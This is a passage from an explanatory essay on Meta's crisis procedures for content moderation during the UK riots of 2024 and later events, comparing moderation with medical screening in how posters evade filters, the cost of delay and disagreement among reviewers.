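Meta's procedures for sudden events resemble a novelty trigger more closely than anything in its ordinary queue does, but they assess the whole situation rather than each post. Under the Crisis Policy Protocol, which dates from 2022, the company can designate a place as a temporary high-risk location and tighten its rules there. It did this for the UK on 6 August 2024, eight days after the attack and one day before the riots ended. The Board said this was too late and asked for fixed criteria that would activate the protocol immediately.

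Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), a page the company later updated with its reply, describes a second procedure, the Crisis Assessment Framework. Meta's staff check whether reports from users or regulators have risen, whether the usual detection tools can adequately track the new content, and whether ordinary review is falling behind. If they declare a crisis, reviewers often get instructions to pass possible incitement to in-house teams, who work to time limits and may apply context-dependent rules. Meta used the framework during protests in Turkey in March 2025 and the conflict between India and Pakistan that May.

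This approach could catch the image of the giant man, because staff who know about the riots would read the hashtag differently in every post that contains it. It also lets a few specialists write guidance for thousands of reviewers instead of judging each post themselves. But it depends on someone noticing the crisis early, and user reports rise only after people have seen the posts. Meta has not published how accurate the specialist teams are, so it is unknown whether they would have decided differently about the two images.

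### How moderation differs from medicine

Unlike tumours, people who post banned content can adapt to screening. A drug dealer whose post is removed can replace the drug's name with an emoji and try again, learning a little more each time about what the software catches. A confidence threshold that works well in January may work badly by March, because the posts that survive are the ones that resemble harmless content. A novelty trigger would have the same problem, since people would try to make their posts look ordinary to avoid it.

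A review queue filled by random sampling is hard to evade. Meta already labels samples of content to estimate the prevalence of violations, and it could use the same labels to find violations its triggers miss. But Meta has begun using AI to help with this measurement. If that AI also fails to recognize a code word, posts that use it will be missing from both the review queue and the error rate.

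Delay also does more harm on a social network than in most screening. Suppose a harmful post gets 100 views in its first hour, the number doubles every hour, and interest stops after ten hours. The total is about 102,000 views. Removing the post after three hours prevents 99% of them, but removing it after nine hours prevents only half. A specialist who recognises the violation 90% of the time but needs nine hours prevents 45% of the views on average. An ordinary reviewer who recognises it 60% of the time after three hours prevents about 60%, so the less accurate reviewer is the better choice for a fast-spreading post.

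A platform can change this calculation by slowing a post's spread until a specialist can review it. During the riots, Meta did something similar with posts that fact-checkers had rated false, leaving them up but showing them to fewer people. Slowing the spread makes a mistake less serious whether the post turns out to be harmful or legitimate, but a legitimate post about a fast-moving event may lose most of its audience before anyone clears it.

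The last difference is that reviewers often disagree about the right answer, and no later test shows who was right. In one case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why two reviewers had removed a post that its rules allowed as reporting. Meta doesn't require moderators to record their reasons. When Meta changed its training for reviewers in 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to how reviewers labelled the samples, so the content itself may not have changed.

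Platforms can also change their rules overnight. In the first half of 2025, they made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. Meta's guidance prohibited claims that members of a religion "kill" until January 2025, when Meta began allowing them. A model trained on the older decisions would be confidently wrong about such a post, which is neither ambiguous nor novel, and only someone who knew about the new rule could correct it.

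The Oversight Board is preparing industry-wide guidance on moderation with language models, drawing partly on confidential access to Meta's new system. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) includes the question of how platforms should route content and escalate it to people. Platforms could answer part of that question by comparing triggers for human review on their own posts. Because reviewers disagree, several would have to judge each post without seeing the AI's answer or one another's.
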